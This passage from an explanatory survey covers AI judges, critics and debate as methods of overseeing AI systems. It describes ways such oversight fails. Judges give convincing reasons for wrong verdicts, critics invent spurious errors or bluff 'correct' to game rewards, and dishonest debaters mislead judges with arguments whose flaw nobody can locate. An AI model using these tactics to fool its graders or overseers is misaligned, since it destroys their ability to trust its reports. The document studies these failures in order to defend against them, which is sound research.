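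A judge can also reject a proof for a fault that is real but unimportant. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 sound proofs, and in 94 of these cases it was too strict, often about conventional omissions or notation. Anyone checking a judge's reasons therefore has to consider whether an error matters as well as whether it exists.

Kong and colleagues also trained two versions of a judge, one rewarded only for its verdicts and the other for its reasons as well. On 94 new proofs, the first correctly rejected 67.3% of the flawed ones and the second 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the sound ones. The difference is only a few proofs, but it suggests that rewarding reasons can also improve verdicts.

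### Matching human reasons

Many judges compare two responses to an open-ended request, where there may be no definite error to confirm. For such cases, Wang, Liu and colleagues (*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, February 2026) compared the judge's reasons with those of human experts.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Experts preferred response B. They noted that response A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, while B didn't mention playing in advance, which the user had asked for. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 made three of the experts' four points and o3-mini made none. Instead, o3-mini praised B's emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length.

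The researchers used a language model to split the experts' explanations into separate reasons and match them with the judge's. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason, so a vague remark can't count several times. Each match gets a score from 0 to 1, and for one comparison the measure is:

rationale consistency = total of the match scores / number of human reasons

Averaged over all comparisons, even the best of the 19 models they tested scored only about 40%.

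They then trained judges with a combined reward:

reward = reasons score × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the judge's verdict matches the human one and 0 otherwise. The reasons score is higher when the reasons that match human ones come early in the judge's list. At each match, the researchers calculate the share of the judge's reasons so far that match. They then add these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. With four human reasons, a judge whose first and third reasons match scores (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. If only the third and fourth match, the judge scores (1/3 + 2/4)/4, or 0.21. The reasons score is 0 if the judge's verdict differs from the human one.

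The table shows rationale consistency before and after training, in percent. The judges trained on mixed tasks, so creative writing tests how well this consistency transfers.

| Training | Mixed tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Verdict and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Rewarding the judge only for its verdicts made its reasons less like the experts'. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, whereas rewarding reasons brought that share close to zero. An overseer who watched only verdicts would have missed the change, because the judges trained with and without rewards for reasons earned nearly the same verdict reward during training.

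The difference did show in later tests. Rewarding reasons raised the average score on two judging benchmarks from 76.8 to 82.9 for a 14-billion-parameter judge, and from 80.3 to 84.6 for a larger one. Another model, trained using the larger judge, scored 69.1 on creative writing when the judge had been rewarded for its reasons and 62.0 when it had not.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, since the verdict didn't affect the reward. They conclude that the reward needs to depend on both the verdict and the reasons.

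This approach is expensive because people have to write down their reasons. It also rewards agreement with the experts rather than being right, so a judge that finds a real fault the experts overlooked gets no credit for it.

### Good-sounding reasons for wrong verdicts

An easier check would test only whether a judge's reasons support its verdict. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that this check would pass many wrong verdicts. For their test, *PRIMEAPE* (unrelated to PRIME), they collected human preferences and reasons for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, then tested 12 judges.

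An automatic method found that when a judge disagreed with the human preference, the judge's written reasons supported its own verdict in about 66% of cases. The true figure is probably higher. People who read a sample of these reasons without seeing the responses could identify the judge's wrong verdict from 87% of them and the human verdict from only 2%.

The reasons did differ in content. By an automatic measure, reasons for wrong verdicts covered 21% to 23% of what the human annotators wrote, while reasons for correct verdicts covered 36% to 39%. So comparing a judge's reasons with trusted human reasons can reveal something that checking them against the judge's own verdict can't. But only one annotator initially labelled each pair, and some of the "wrong" verdicts may just reflect different tastes on matters such as which response sounds more natural.

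Asking judges for reasons didn't reliably improve their verdicts either. It raised average agreement with people by 1.4 points on a 100-point measure when judges assessed five criteria together, but lowered it by 1.5 points when they assessed each criterion separately.

### The second judge can be fooled too

Checking a judge's reasons usually takes another judge, which can also make mistakes. Adding a third judge to check the second raises the same problem.

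Shao and colleagues reply that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one, which is plausible when the report is specific. Anyone can check that 21 is 3 × 7, even if they wouldn't have thought to try a list containing only 5. But a vague claim that an inequality "fails in some cases" may be as hard to check as the proof itself.

Kong and colleagues' second judge agreed with experts 96.7% of the time, but it could see the experts' analysis of each proof. This agreement is good evidence that a model can compare two sets of reasons, but weaker evidence that it can check them unaided. A judge that examines only reported errors also can't find errors the critic missed.

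The second judge doesn't need to be very accurate if its mistakes are random. In a model of grading errors that Gupta and Joshi describe, such mistakes multiply the strength of the training signal by:

1 − share of bad answers accepted − share of good answers rejected

Suppose the second judge accepts 30% of invented errors and rejects 20% of real ones. The incentive to name real errors is then half as strong, but it remains. In the 100-proof example, the careless critic would earn 21, which is 30% of 70. The careful critic would earn 57.6, which is 80% of 42 plus the 24 sound proofs it passed. The careless critic would earn more only if the second judge accepted over 82% of invented errors.

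But *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) points to evidence that graders' mistakes follow patterns, and that these patterns determine whether training stalls or collapses. If the second judge always accepts the complaint that a proof "applies a theorem without checking its conditions", a critic can earn 70 by making it every time. (Spurious critiques can pay in debate too.)

Another response is to use several judges or ask one judge several times. Shao and colleagues labelled new proofs by running the verifier repeatedly and having the meta-verifier check each reported error several times. In their last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human labelling entirely and agreed well with experts in quality checks.

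The check on reasons matters here because repeated readings catch more errors but also produce more false alarms. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of catching an error, 16 readings will all miss it only 3% of the time. But if each reading also has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound proof, 56% of sound proofs will get at least one false objection.

In practice, the readings aren't independent. Kong and colleagues had a judge read each proof eight times and accepted the proof only if it passed every time. The share of flawed proofs rejected rose from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of sound proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. Eight independent readings would have accepted only about 19% of sound proofs, so the judge must have given mostly the same verdicts each time. Rereading caught some errors, but it can't catch those the judge misses every time.

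Different models also share mistakes. When one of the five best judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' test was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time. A majority vote of the five scored 48.9, below the best single judge's 49.4.

### Errors that a program can confirm

Sometimes the overseer can replace the second judge with a program. A critic that calls a piece of code buggy can supply an input on which the code fails. The overseer can then run the code on that input, and the result won't depend on how persuasively the critic writes.

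Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found that this check still leaves the critic another way to cheat. Their models could answer "buggy" with a counterexample, which earned a reward r if a program confirmed it, or "correct", which always earned b. The experiment rewarded "correct" without checking it to imitate bugs that an overseer's tests would miss. On a buggy program, a model whose counterexamples work with probability p earns pr on average for an honest attempt and b for a false "correct", so honesty earns more only if pr is greater than b.

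Before this training, one of their models produced working counterexamples 73.5% of the time. If a confirmed bug and an unchecked "correct" each earned a reward of 1, the model would earn more by calling every program correct. Honest verdicts would earn as much only if the reward for a confirmed bug were at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct".

Setting the reward much higher creates the opposite problem. Before training, two small coding models called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. After 100 training steps, those shares were 79% and 78% when pr was twice b, but only 45% and 52% when pr was three times b. No counterexample to a correct program can earn a reward, but training on the buggy programs made the models more likely to call any program buggy. Each result comes from a single run.

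The program check did more than set the average reward. On a logic task where honesty at first earned slightly less reward than bluffing, the researchers compared the check with random rewards that had the same starting average. All four models with the real check became less honest but then recovered, ending between 68% and 85% honest, while all four with random rewards ended up bluffing almost every time. The models with the real check got better at producing valid evidence, so honesty eventually earned more reward than bluffing.

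Checking the errors a critic reports can't test a verdict of "correct", because that verdict reports none. A critic can therefore avoid the check by calling an answer correct. DeepSeek prevented this by also requiring its verifier's score to match an expert's. An overseer without expert scores could plant known errors in some answers, as OpenAI did, and penalize critics that miss them. McAleese and colleagues warn that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models naturally make, so a critic that finds the planted ones may still miss others.

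## What a debate judge should do when a debater is caught in an error

A critic reports an error and leaves the judge to decide how much it matters. But in a debate, the opponent gains by making the error look fatal, and the debater who made it gains by making it look trivial. The verdict is also the reward used to train both debaters, so a judge who picks the better answer may reward the debater who argued less well.

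### Why a better answer can lose

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, both debaters state their answers before arguing, and whatever one side gains, the other loses. The researchers suggest telling the human judge to choose the debater who gave the most true and useful information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over where someone should go on vacation. Debater A answers Alaska and debater B answers Bali, which sounds warmer. A points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

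Suppose A had switched to Hawaii instead of raising the passport problem. Hawaii is warm and in the United States, so it may be the best of the three. Irving and colleagues want B to win anyway, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. They accept that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk.

The rule against switching answers is meant to shape how debaters play at equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing strategy. Only the opening answer matters once training is over. A learns to open with Hawaii if it can win only by opening with a destination that B can't beat. If A were allowed to switch whenever B found something better, it could open with Alaska without hurting its chances.

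The rule also keeps debates short. The full case for a destination is a huge tree of points and replies, and the judge sees only one path through it. If both debaters make their strongest point at every turn, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as one game between strong Go players is evidence about the best opening move. A debater who jumps to another branch weakens that evidence. For the same reason, B needs to refute only one of A's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for leaving points unanswered. If A's case combines several pieces of weak evidence, A can say how confident it is in each, and B can attack one only if A has overstated it.

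An experiment in the same paper shows how much commitment can help. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing one pixel at a time, six in all, to the judge, a small image classifier that could see nothing else. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its answer, and 88.9% when the liar had to name one digit at the start. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%. But the restriction affected only the liar, and the experiment had no honest debater who made a mistake and wanted to correct it.

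Debaters will often be caught in errors early in training. For example, A may open with Alaska because it hasn't yet learned to consider Hawaii. If A loses and every token in its statements gets the same advantage, training discourages "Hawaii" along with "Alaska". Irving and colleagues recognise that behaviour near the equilibrium will depend on how much judges value a better argument relative to pointing out flaws.

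They also note that a losing debater has a reason to gamble, for instance by misleading the judge, much as a Go player who is behind might start a large fight. A graded score from −1 to 1 would make this less attractive than a simple win or loss. Another suggestion is to use a different agent for each statement, so that no agent has a reason to defend an earlier one's mistake. The judge would then have to assess every statement separately, which is harder than picking an overall winner.

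### Three rules and a list of numbers

In 2020 the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski examined how a judge could apply the instruction. He wanted a rule that rewards honest argument while the debaters are still unskilled, keeps rewarding it once they are good, and is simple enough for a person to follow.

His test case is a judge who can add only two numbers at a time and has to settle a dispute about a long list. Suppose the list is 12, 9, 17, 12, 8, 14, 6, 13, which adds up to 91. Debater A says 92, then debater B says 91. B is supposed to support this by saying that the first four numbers add up to 50 and the last four to 41. The judge can check that 50 + 41 = 91. If A still disagrees, A must say which half is wrong. B then splits that half into pairs, and the dispute comes down to one pair, which the judge can add. For a list of 1,024 numbers, B would make only 19 claims this way, whereas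 adding up the whole list takes 1,023 additions.

The simplest rule is to vote for whichever answer seems more likely to be right. Demski argues that this gives a poor training signal, because catching the other side in an error often won't change the vote. Early in training, both debaters make many false claims, so one more is weak evidence of who is right. The judge also has no reason to believe B's figures for the two halves, and B gains little by offering them. Late in training, the judge expects the first speaker to have chosen the right answer, leaving the second speaker to defend a worse one. The judge may then dismiss B's objections as probable lies, or treat an error that B exposes as an irrelevant slip.

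An example with invented numbers illustrates both problems. Suppose that early in training, the judge is 60% confident that A's answer is right, and debaters make a false claim in 80% of arguments for right answers and 90% of arguments for wrong ones. Catching A in a false claim then lowers the judge's confidence only to 57%. Suppose that late in training, the judge starts out 95% confident in A's answer, and debaters make false claims in 5% of arguments for right answers and 50% of arguments for wrong ones. Catching A now lowers the judge's confidence to 66%, so A wins both debates despite the error.

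A judge can instead treat every statement as established until someone refutes it, and every refutation as decisive until someone refutes that. Judges of school debating competitions do something similar. This rule would give beginners a clear lesson, because it rewards catching an error even when doing so doesn't change the judge's view of the question. But Demski quickly rejects it because it also rewards whoever gets the last word. Once debaters are skilled enough to produce some reply to anything, A can win by asserting in the final turn that the first half adds up to 51. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes borrowing rules from more elaborate competitive debating formats to counter the ways models game debates.

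Under Demski's third option, the first debater caught in a falsehood loses. A falsehood here is a statement that the judge can see is wrong, perhaps with the opponent's help. If neither debater is caught, the judge votes for the more likely answer. Demski liked this rule at first because the debater who stays honest longer wins, so both should learn to stay honest for longer and longer.

But a debater can avoid exposure by giving no reasons. In a dispute Demski imagines, A says a total is 92 and refuses to support it. B says it is 91 and gives a subtotal for each half. A replies that B is lying but won't say where. The judge can't add up either half, so neither debater is caught. The judge then falls back on trusting the first speaker, and A wins with the wrong total.

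B would have done at least as well by keeping quiet, because each reason B gives is another chance to make an error. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, B has a 2% risk of making a false claim when stating only the total. If B makes the 19 claims needed for the list of 1,024 numbers, the risk of at least one false claim is 32%. The rule therefore discourages debaters from giving the explanations the judge needs.

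Instant loss works better when the judge decides how much evidence each side must give. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) imagine a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposing views each submit four historical examples. The politician checks all eight, and an economist loses at once if any of their examples doesn't support their side.

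Both economists can find four valid examples, so passing the check doesn't show who is right. The politician therefore announces an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The side with more examples is more likely to satisfy it. Suppose one side has 32 examples and the other has 8. If the politician asked each side for one example and favoured whichever came higher in a random ranking, the weaker side would win 20% of the time. Ranking sets of four would reduce this to about 0.2%, because the stronger side can form 35,960 such sets and the weaker side only 70.

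Ranking every possible set would be impractical because the politician's 200 historical periods form about 65 million sets. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The instant loss is safe here only because both economists know every case and the politician can fully check each example. An honest debater who sometimes makes mistakes would need more protection.

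### What an unchallenged claim shows

Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 paper, replied that what a judge can infer from an unchallenged claim depends on how much of the debate is left. With no rounds left, the judge should make a best guess. With some left, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended every unchallenged statement in the remaining rounds. If someone challenges a statement, the debate moves to it and the judge rules only on that statement.

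Suppose one round remains in the debate over the list of eight numbers, and B has said that the halves add up to 50 and 41. If A disputed the 50, B could split that half into pairs that add up to 21 and 29, and the judge could check whichever pair A rejected. So if A challenges neither half, the judge has good reason to accept both. A can no longer win by calling B a liar without saying where the lie is, because a debater who gives reasons beats one who neither gives reasons nor challenges them.

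The same silence would mean much less for a longer list. Each extra round doubles the length of list that the debaters can reduce to a single pair, so three rounds are enough for 16 numbers but not for 1,024. Demski worried that debaters who know when a debate will end could save their indefensible claims for the last turn, and he suggested ending the debate at a random point. Under Christiano's rule, the judge instead gives little weight to a claim that nobody has time to test, unless it is obvious.

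Christiano accepts that the assumption is false early in training, when debaters can't reliably defend true claims or attack false ones. Even late in training, if neither debater challenges a claim, the judge can conclude only that neither expects to gain much by challenging it. He calls it an open research question what a judge should conclude when two conflicting answers could both survive the remaining rounds.

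### Rewarding debaters by the judge's confidence

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended having the judge go by their honest opinion. She suggested starting the debaters off with transcripts of human debates and other data on human behavior to deal with the weak signal early on. She preferred yes-or-no questions, with one debater assigned to each side, to stop the judge from trusting whoever spoke first. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his concerns. One drawback is that many useful answers are neither yes nor no, such as "it depends" or "the question assumes something false".

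For open questions, Kosoy proposed that the judge state a probability p₁ that A's answer is right and a probability p₂ that B's is. The rewards would be:

A's reward = p₁ − p₂

B's reward = p₂ − p₁

This answers part of Demski's objection, because an error can lower A's reward without changing the winner. If exactly one answer is right, the drop from 95% to 66% in the invented example cuts A's reward from 0.90 to 0.31. The drop from 60% to 57% cuts it only from 0.20 to 0.14, so the signal early in training is still weak.

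If both debaters give the same answer, both get zero. Demski thought training might then stall, while Kosoy expected the debaters to keep looking for answers that earn more. She conceded that they would have less reason to look for flaws in each other's answers, and that a judge who gets used to good answers may stop checking them carefully.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes training that rewards debaters in a similar way. If a judge is 75% confident in one answer, the debater arguing for it gets a small reward and the opponent gets a small penalty. Debaters also have to support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a link to a scientific paper or code to run. Without that evidence, the judge might be confident only because a debater misled them.

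### Rules for human debates about physics

*Writeup* describes rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in late 2019 by having people debate. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a worse one. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

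Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered attention away from the weak parts of their arguments, so the researchers made the format stricter.

In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. A conceded objection becomes part of that debater's own argument. If a debater challenges an objection, the next round is about that objection alone, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate. When nobody challenges an objection, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge compares the positions in the latest round.

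In one example, two debaters argue about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The honest debater says 8 and the dishonest one says 9. Only four primes lie between 10 and 20, so the dishonest debater has to claim there are five up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), the dishonest debater challenges this, and the next round is about the primes up to 10.

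The dishonest debater now claims that two of these primes lie between 5 and 10. This is false if the range excludes 5, since only 7 qualifies. It is true if the range includes 5, but then the argument counts 5 twice, because 5 is also one of the three primes up to 5. The honest debater asks what "between" means, and the dishonest debater chooses the range that excludes 5. The judge can then settle the whole debate by deciding only whether there are one or two primes from 6 to 10.

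Conceding an error does not save an answer that depends on it. If the dishonest debater had conceded that there are four primes up to 10, the concession would have become part of their argument, and the judge would have seen 4 + 4 offered in support of 9.

The judge should assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and never misleads. If the judge catches a debater lying or misleading, the other must be the honest one, so the debater who was caught loses. The judge can also accept anything both debaters agree on. Looking for proof of a lie is often easier than weighing two whole arguments, especially on a subject the judge doesn't know.

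The rule can work at equilibrium even if the assumption is false. If honest play beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, however the judge would rule between two liars. That ruling may matter a great deal early in training, when both debaters make false claims. Barnes and colleagues worry that the rule won't reliably reward being less dishonest, so debaters may have no gradual path to honesty. One reader replied that the more blatant liar would usually be caught first. That would help if judges punished every lie, but they would then also punish errors that don't affect the answer.

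### Why ambiguity can't simply lose

A judge who punishes every proven deception might want to punish vagueness too, since dishonest debaters exploit it. In one physics debate, a debater argued that an iceberg sinks lower when air escapes from it, so its displacement increases and water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air it held. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but water would spill over only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they don't. The dishonest debater can switch between the two meanings, depending on which step the opponent attacks.

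Barnes and colleagues don't let the judge punish ambiguity automatically, because even honest debaters can't avoid it. Nobody can define every physical term in 250 characters, and separating one small claim from the rest of an argument removes context that would have made it clear. If any ambiguity meant losing, an honest debater would lose for saying "displacement" in a sentence most physicists would understand.

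In cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater from the moment just after it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent attacked later, so it can't choose whichever meaning has become convenient. In the iceberg debate, the opponent asks whether the term includes the air. If the copy says no, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it says yes, the opponent attacks the claim that the displacement increases. The opponent can ask several times, and contradictory answers are evidence of deception.

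An AI developer can save a copy of a model, but the researchers couldn't copy their human debaters, so they relied partly on good faith. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debate went back to the earlier statement and continued from there. The researchers also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate would answer the same question.

Cross-examination makes concession fairer because it shows whether a claim is false or just badly worded before anyone has to concede. But it could also reward debaters for being unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of themselves, which Barnes and colleagues expect to make training unstable.

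### The right answer with one bad step

The list of numbers shows how concession works for an honest debater who makes a mistake. Suppose the dispute is now about the last four numbers, 8, 14, 6 and 13. B says they add up to 41 because the two pairs make 22 and 18. The total is right, but the second pair makes 19. A says the total is 42 because the pairs make 22 and 20. Each objects that 6 + 13 is 19.

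If both concede, B's argument becomes 22 + 19 = 41, which is correct, and A's becomes 22 + 19 = 42, which the judge can see is wrong. If B instead defends the 18, the next round is about 6 + 13, and B loses the whole debate despite having the right total.

When the opponent finds an error and the debater is allowed to correct it, the debater decides whether the argument still works once corrected, and the judge only has to check the new version. Under charitable reconstruction, the judge would have to notice the bad step, repair it and decide whether the answer still follows. Letting the debater make the correction suits a judge who knows less than the debaters, because the debater usually knows better which steps the answer depends on.

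The incentives also favour the debater with the right answer. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −1, and defending a bad step fools the judge 20% of the time. Defending the step is then worth −0.6 on average to either debater. Conceding it is worth 1 to B, whose answer survives, and −1 to A, whose answer doesn't, so B should concede and A should defend the step.

If conceding carries no penalty, though, debaters have little reason to check their claims before making them. They could make many shaky claims and withdraw the ones their opponent catches. A penalty of 0.1 for each concession would discourage this and still leave B much better off conceding. Christiano described a planned revision with a similar effect, in which the debaters return to the original question after the narrow dispute. A debater who made an untenable claim would be penalized for it but could still win the rest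 of the debate.

Under the assumption of perfect honesty, one debater never says anything false, so a judge could take B's 18, an innocent slip, as proof that B is the dishonest one. The rule condemns only lying and misleading, but the judge may be unable to tell these from honest mistakes. For concession to work, the judge has to treat a prompt correction differently from a contradiction that comes out only under cross-examination.

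The table compares B's position under each rule, supposing that A has exposed the slip.

| Rule | Effect of the slip on B | What pays for B |
|---|---|---|
| The 2018 rule, applied strictly | One exposed flaw can lose the debate | Defending the step or distracting the judge |
| Vote for the likelier answer | Small, since 41 still follows | Admitting and correcting it |
| Unrefuted statements stand | A's objection stands until B answers it | Getting in the last reply |
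| First falsehood loses | B loses at once | Giving fewer reasons next time |
| Concede or challenge | None if B concedes, fatal if B challenges | Conceding |

If the judge votes for the more likely answer, B does as well as under the concession rule, but the judge has to work out that the error is harmless. That is easy with four numbers but may be impossible in a physics debate.

Judges also have to be careful about what they infer from a concession, because a debater may concede an objection it could probably defeat. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that they would probably have accepted a conceded objection if the debaters had argued about it, but the researchers were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. A debater who would win 90% of the time after conceding should concede even an objection it could defeat 80% of the time, because challenging the objection puts the whole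 debate at risk.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, describe changes they had made by December 2020. Judges now decide which of two answers to a question is better, not whether a claim is true, and a debater who objects can propose a better answer. In the list example, A could propose 19 in place of 18, which would give B the correction as well as the complaint. The debaters can also argue about whether a set of true claims is misleading. A debater has to give up a small part of its score to choose the next dispute, so that the debaters don't keep raising the same one.

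Barnes and Christiano also stopped training debaters simply to win, because this rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer, the exaggerating debater wins 98% of the time. They therefore score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what turned out to be true. When the claim is true, the honest debater scores only 0.02 less than its opponent for admitting a 2% doubt. When the claim is false, the exaggerating debater scores 5.3 less, so it does worse on average.

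These rules still depend on someone spotting the error, but Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

### Making it pay to stop

Demski returned to the problem in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* and proposed scoring each turn separately. A debater gets 1 point for a reply that seems to refute the previous argument decisively, and nothing for conceding or for an unconvincing reply. A debater whose argument is refuted loses 2 points. Because the points add up over the debate, a debater who makes one bad argument doesn't have to defend it to the end.

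In his example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first then points out that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues avoid sugary food. This also convinces the judge, which reverses the points. The second system has no honest reply and concedes, losing no further points.

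The penalty is larger than the gain because the debate might end before anyone can expose a false reply. Let p be the chance that it ends after each turn, and suppose the opponent always refutes a false reply if the debate continues. With a penalty of 1 point, a false reply earns 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is always better than the zero earned by conceding. With a penalty of 2, it earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is worse than conceding if p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the two averages are +0.1 and −0.8. If the opponent sometimes fails to refute a false reply, conceding is still better at this p with a penalty of 2, as long as the opponent succeeds at least 56% of the time.

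The drawback is that one side's loss no longer equals the other's gain. If both debaters can produce convincing but false refutations, each may prefer to stop early to avoid losing 2 points, leaving real flaws unmentioned. Even honest debaters would concede so quickly that they got little practice at exposing errors. Irving and colleagues already feared that debaters might lose this skill once they had learned to be honest.

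After a discussion with the AI researcher Rohin Shah, Demski conceded that he had given little argument for preferring this scoring rule. He had wanted to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever. But if a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, a human judge can't tell honest debaters from dishonest ones, however the points are awarded.

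## Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

Rules about conceding and challenging only work if a debater can find the error. Barnes and Christiano encountered cases where a dishonest debater presented a long argument for a false answer, and both debaters knew it must contain a mistake but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and had no fix for them.

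### A number whose factors nobody can name

Their simplest example is the question of whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors besides itself. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but showing that they exist is easy, because a test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 91 were prime, then by Fermat's little theorem 2^90 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. It leaves 64, which shows that 91 isn't prime without finding its factors, 7 and 13.

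The honest debater runs a test of this kind on RSA-2048 and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could always tell could find a factor by trying about a thousand values of X. The best the honest debater can do is say that the first claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that if it is true, the second must be false.

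The dishonest debater can answer in kind, by insisting that the proof about the test contains a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano offer this only as a simple illustration and don't think it would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. The opponent should be able to find any mistake in the proof, but nobody should expect the honest debater to find a factor. A judge could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring, though other obfuscated arguments are harder to recognise.

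### The same trick in physics

One of their physics problems was about a ball on a string. In a familiar puzzle of this type, the question is whether a ball speeds up as its string winds around a pole. Without friction it doesn't, because the string always pulls at right angles to the ball's motion. A debater may know this and still be unable to find the mistake in a long argument about forces and angles whose conclusion is that the ball speeds up.

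Barnes and Christiano mapped out dishonest arguments for three problems, involving a ball, a train on a circular track and a floating iceberg. Each wrong answer rested on a few smaller claims, which in turn rested on others. The early branches didn't show which half of the argument contained the mistake, and the researchers knew no easier way to find it than reading every claim. One reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem had doubted every part equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

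The general method is for the dishonest debater to pick a claim that an honest debater might make. The claim should be likely to be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and supports both statements in the same way.

The recipe is easiest to follow in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, since logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, only the second assertion is false. Either way, exactly one assertion is false, and nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Splitting every assertion the same way for seven rounds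 gives 128 assertions, exactly one of them false.

The evidence from physics is weaker than the logic. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that debaters can make arguments with flaws nobody can locate. After writing and reviewing some of these arguments, the team judged that a practised debater could become good at making them. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes added that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious to an experienced debater, because arguments from energy are usually simpler. But the debater would struggle to justify that kind of hunch to a judge who knows little physics.

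### Why generous and strict judges both fail

A judge who rejected every long argument of this type would also reject honest ones, which can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano had expanded less than half of one honest argument and already had about 30 claims. The debaters' largest disagreement about any claim at the end of a branch was whether it was roughly 100% or 96% likely to be true. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of such a claim to side with the honest debater, and that is probably too much to expect.

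Suppose an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them. One debater defends it, and the other says it contains an error but can't say where.

| Judge's rule | Sound argument | Argument with one hidden error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless someone shows an error | Accepted | Accepted |
| Reject if there is probably an error somewhere | Rejected | Rejected |

If judges must accept an argument until someone locates its flaw, they reward false conclusions, which teaches debaters to build obfuscated arguments. If judges can reject an argument without locating a flaw, anyone can defeat a long, honest argument by saying that it must contain a mistake. Charitable reconstruction doesn't help, because the judge can't repair a step without knowing which one is broken. Strict grading doesn't help either, because every step is written out and looks fine.

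The judge could instead check some steps at random. If one step in a 100-step argument is wrong, checking ten steps has a 10% chance of finding it. If the judge at first thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one hidden error, finding no error in ten steps raises the probability that it is sound from 50% to only 53%. The judge would need to check 90 steps to have a 90% chance of finding the error.

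Random checks work much better if the conclusion can still hold when a few steps are wrong. Suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least ten of the 100 steps are bad. If it is false, ten checks will find at least one bad step about 67% of the time, and 20 checks will do so about 90% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checking would expose its flaws. The argument must either be short enough for the checks to find a single error, or have a conclusion that holds unless there are many errors.

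An overseer who can check nearly every step has little need for a debate. The debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could read them. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of an argument a person can follow may be far too long to write, even when an AI system can check a short version. Debaters can therefore explore only a small part of the long version, which brings back the problem of finding the right part.

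The original theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power, so they could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano think that with real debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with the computing power they have.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what the critic has to do. The critic no longer has to find the bad step, only to say how likely each step is to be true. (The main theorem in the first version contained an error, which a revision in July 2026 corrected.) The debate goes as follows:

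1. The prover, Alice, answers a yes-or-no question.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
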